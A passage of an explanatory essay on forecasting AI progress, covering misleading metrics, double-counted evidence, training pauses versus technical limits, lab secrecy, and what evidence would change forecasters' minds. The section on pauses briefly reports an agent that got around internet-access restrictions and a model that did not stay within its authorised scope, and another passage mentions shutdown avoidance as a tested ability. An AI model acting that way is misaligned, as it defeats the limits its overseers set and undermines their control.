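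Some popular measures are misleading because people change how they work. Cotra and Narayanan discuss one proposed by Steve Newman, the share of problems reported on GitHub that are solved by AI rather than by people. Once AI can solve one type of problem, people use it for all problems of that type and only the ones it can't solve remain open, so the share doesn't measure the same thing over time. Counting insurance claims above a certain value, or programs that people use, partly avoids this.

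The table includes insurance because mistakes there are expensive. Narayanan thinks that how well agents work depends a lot on how much harm their errors do. He found that tools that research a topic and write a report were more useful than shopping agents, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. An agent that sorts photographs unsupervised would therefore be weak evidence for either side. A law that requires a person to sign every claim would support the pragmatists, since slow legal change is part of their explanation for gradual adoption.

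It is also a mistake to count the same evidence twice. Suppose agents completing longer real tasks has a likelihood ratio of six and faster ECI growth has a ratio of four. Multiplying them gives 24, enough to move someone from 20% to 86%. But better models would probably cause both. Once someone knows that agents can do nine-hour tasks, faster ECI growth might have a ratio of only 1.2, and the two observations together would move them from 20% to about 64%.

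### When a pause looks like a limit

AI progress can also slow because companies choose to slow it. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

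On a chart of public models, a pause like this can look the same as a technical limit, but a short pause hardly matters. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week pause would leave the horizon less than a tenth below its trend, far too little for METR to detect. A six-month pause would leave it at less than a third of its trend value.

The best way to tell whether a pause or a technical limit slowed a lab's progress is to see what happens when training restarts. If the lab soon returns to its old pace, the pause was probably the cause. If it trains at full scale for a year and still improves slowly, a technical limit is more likely. Rivals' progress is another check, because a limit on current methods should affect all the labs that use them, while a pause at OpenAI should not slow down Google.

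The reasons for pausing training can also be evidence. A model that acts outside its authorised scope has the kind of reliability problem that pragmatists expect to delay deployment. The believers can answer that companies would not stop training a model that posed little danger.

Warnings about superintelligence may also delay it. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If governments did this because they believed a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, their action could make the forecast wrong.

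A pause in training would justify extending the deadlines in the table by the length of the pause, as long as the company announced it at the time and outside evaluators confirmed that training had stopped. Without these conditions, people who expect imminent superintelligence could blame any missed date on caution, and a lab could describe a delay as a safety measure when the real cause was a disappointing model.

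Secrecy makes this harder to check. Toner and colleagues say companies publish little about automated research because they have little incentive to collect the data, the data could help competitors, and they may prefer to release figures that attract investors. New legal duties might help, but Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share.

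*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes disclosure in five areas, including which research tasks AI can automate and how far each company has got. Outsiders can already follow productivity, software releases and, with help from regulators, insurance claims. They cannot measure task lengths inside a company or know when AI has taken over its research unless the company tells them.

Secrecy could make fast progress look slow. If a lab keeps its best model for its own research, public scores may level off just as progress inside the lab speeds up. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how far a company's internal models are ahead of those it sells. Longer safety testing can also widen that gap, so the company would have to explain the gap as well as disclose it.

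### What would change their minds

In his April 2025 debate with Cotra, Narayanan named several things that would change his views:

- a general assistant that could send emails and book flights, and worked well enough without special setup that he would want to use it
- an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall
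- a practical skill that AI learned mostly in the lab, such as driving a car or writing an effective legal complaint after talking to the client
- AI systems with broad authority inside AI companies, for example to lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

He called the agent for shopping or weddings "super convincing" and the authority inside companies "really strong evidence". Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research is a step towards that authority, but Claude leads this research under human supervision, and leading a research project is very different from controlling a budget.

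This list makes Narayanan's position easier to test, even though he and Kapoor claim that a breakthrough should not count against their thesis. The list and the claim are compatible if "breakthrough" means a better model, since most items on the list are about reliability, trust or learning without real-world practice.

In July 2026 he added a broader condition. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine-learning conference, defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This condition is weak because it doesn't specify how large a speed-up would count as a discontinuity. AI may already have made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a pragmatist could call that increase and each later one continuous.

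Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen do not seem to have published a similar list, but they change their forecasts when new measurements appear, as they did after METR's report on Anthropic. They expect AI to stop failing at simple tasks within about ten years, so if AI still could not reliably book a flight in 2035, that would be evidence against their view.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the group worried about AI said they would become less concerned if evaluators had still found no dangerous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown, by 2030. Cotra described a range of possible routes to powerful AI, from a single brilliant algorithm to billions of examples for each job. She thinks the route that needs more data would be safer, because problems would appear first in smaller forms. If labs in 2029 still have to collect large amounts of new data for every occupation, the sudden change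 she fears will look much less likely.

One missed date would not refute the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because they are spread over many years. Lifland, for example, has put some probability on the automated coder arriving after 2070. If it had not arrived by 2035, that would be consistent with his forecast, but he would have to give up most of the probability he had placed on the years around 2030.
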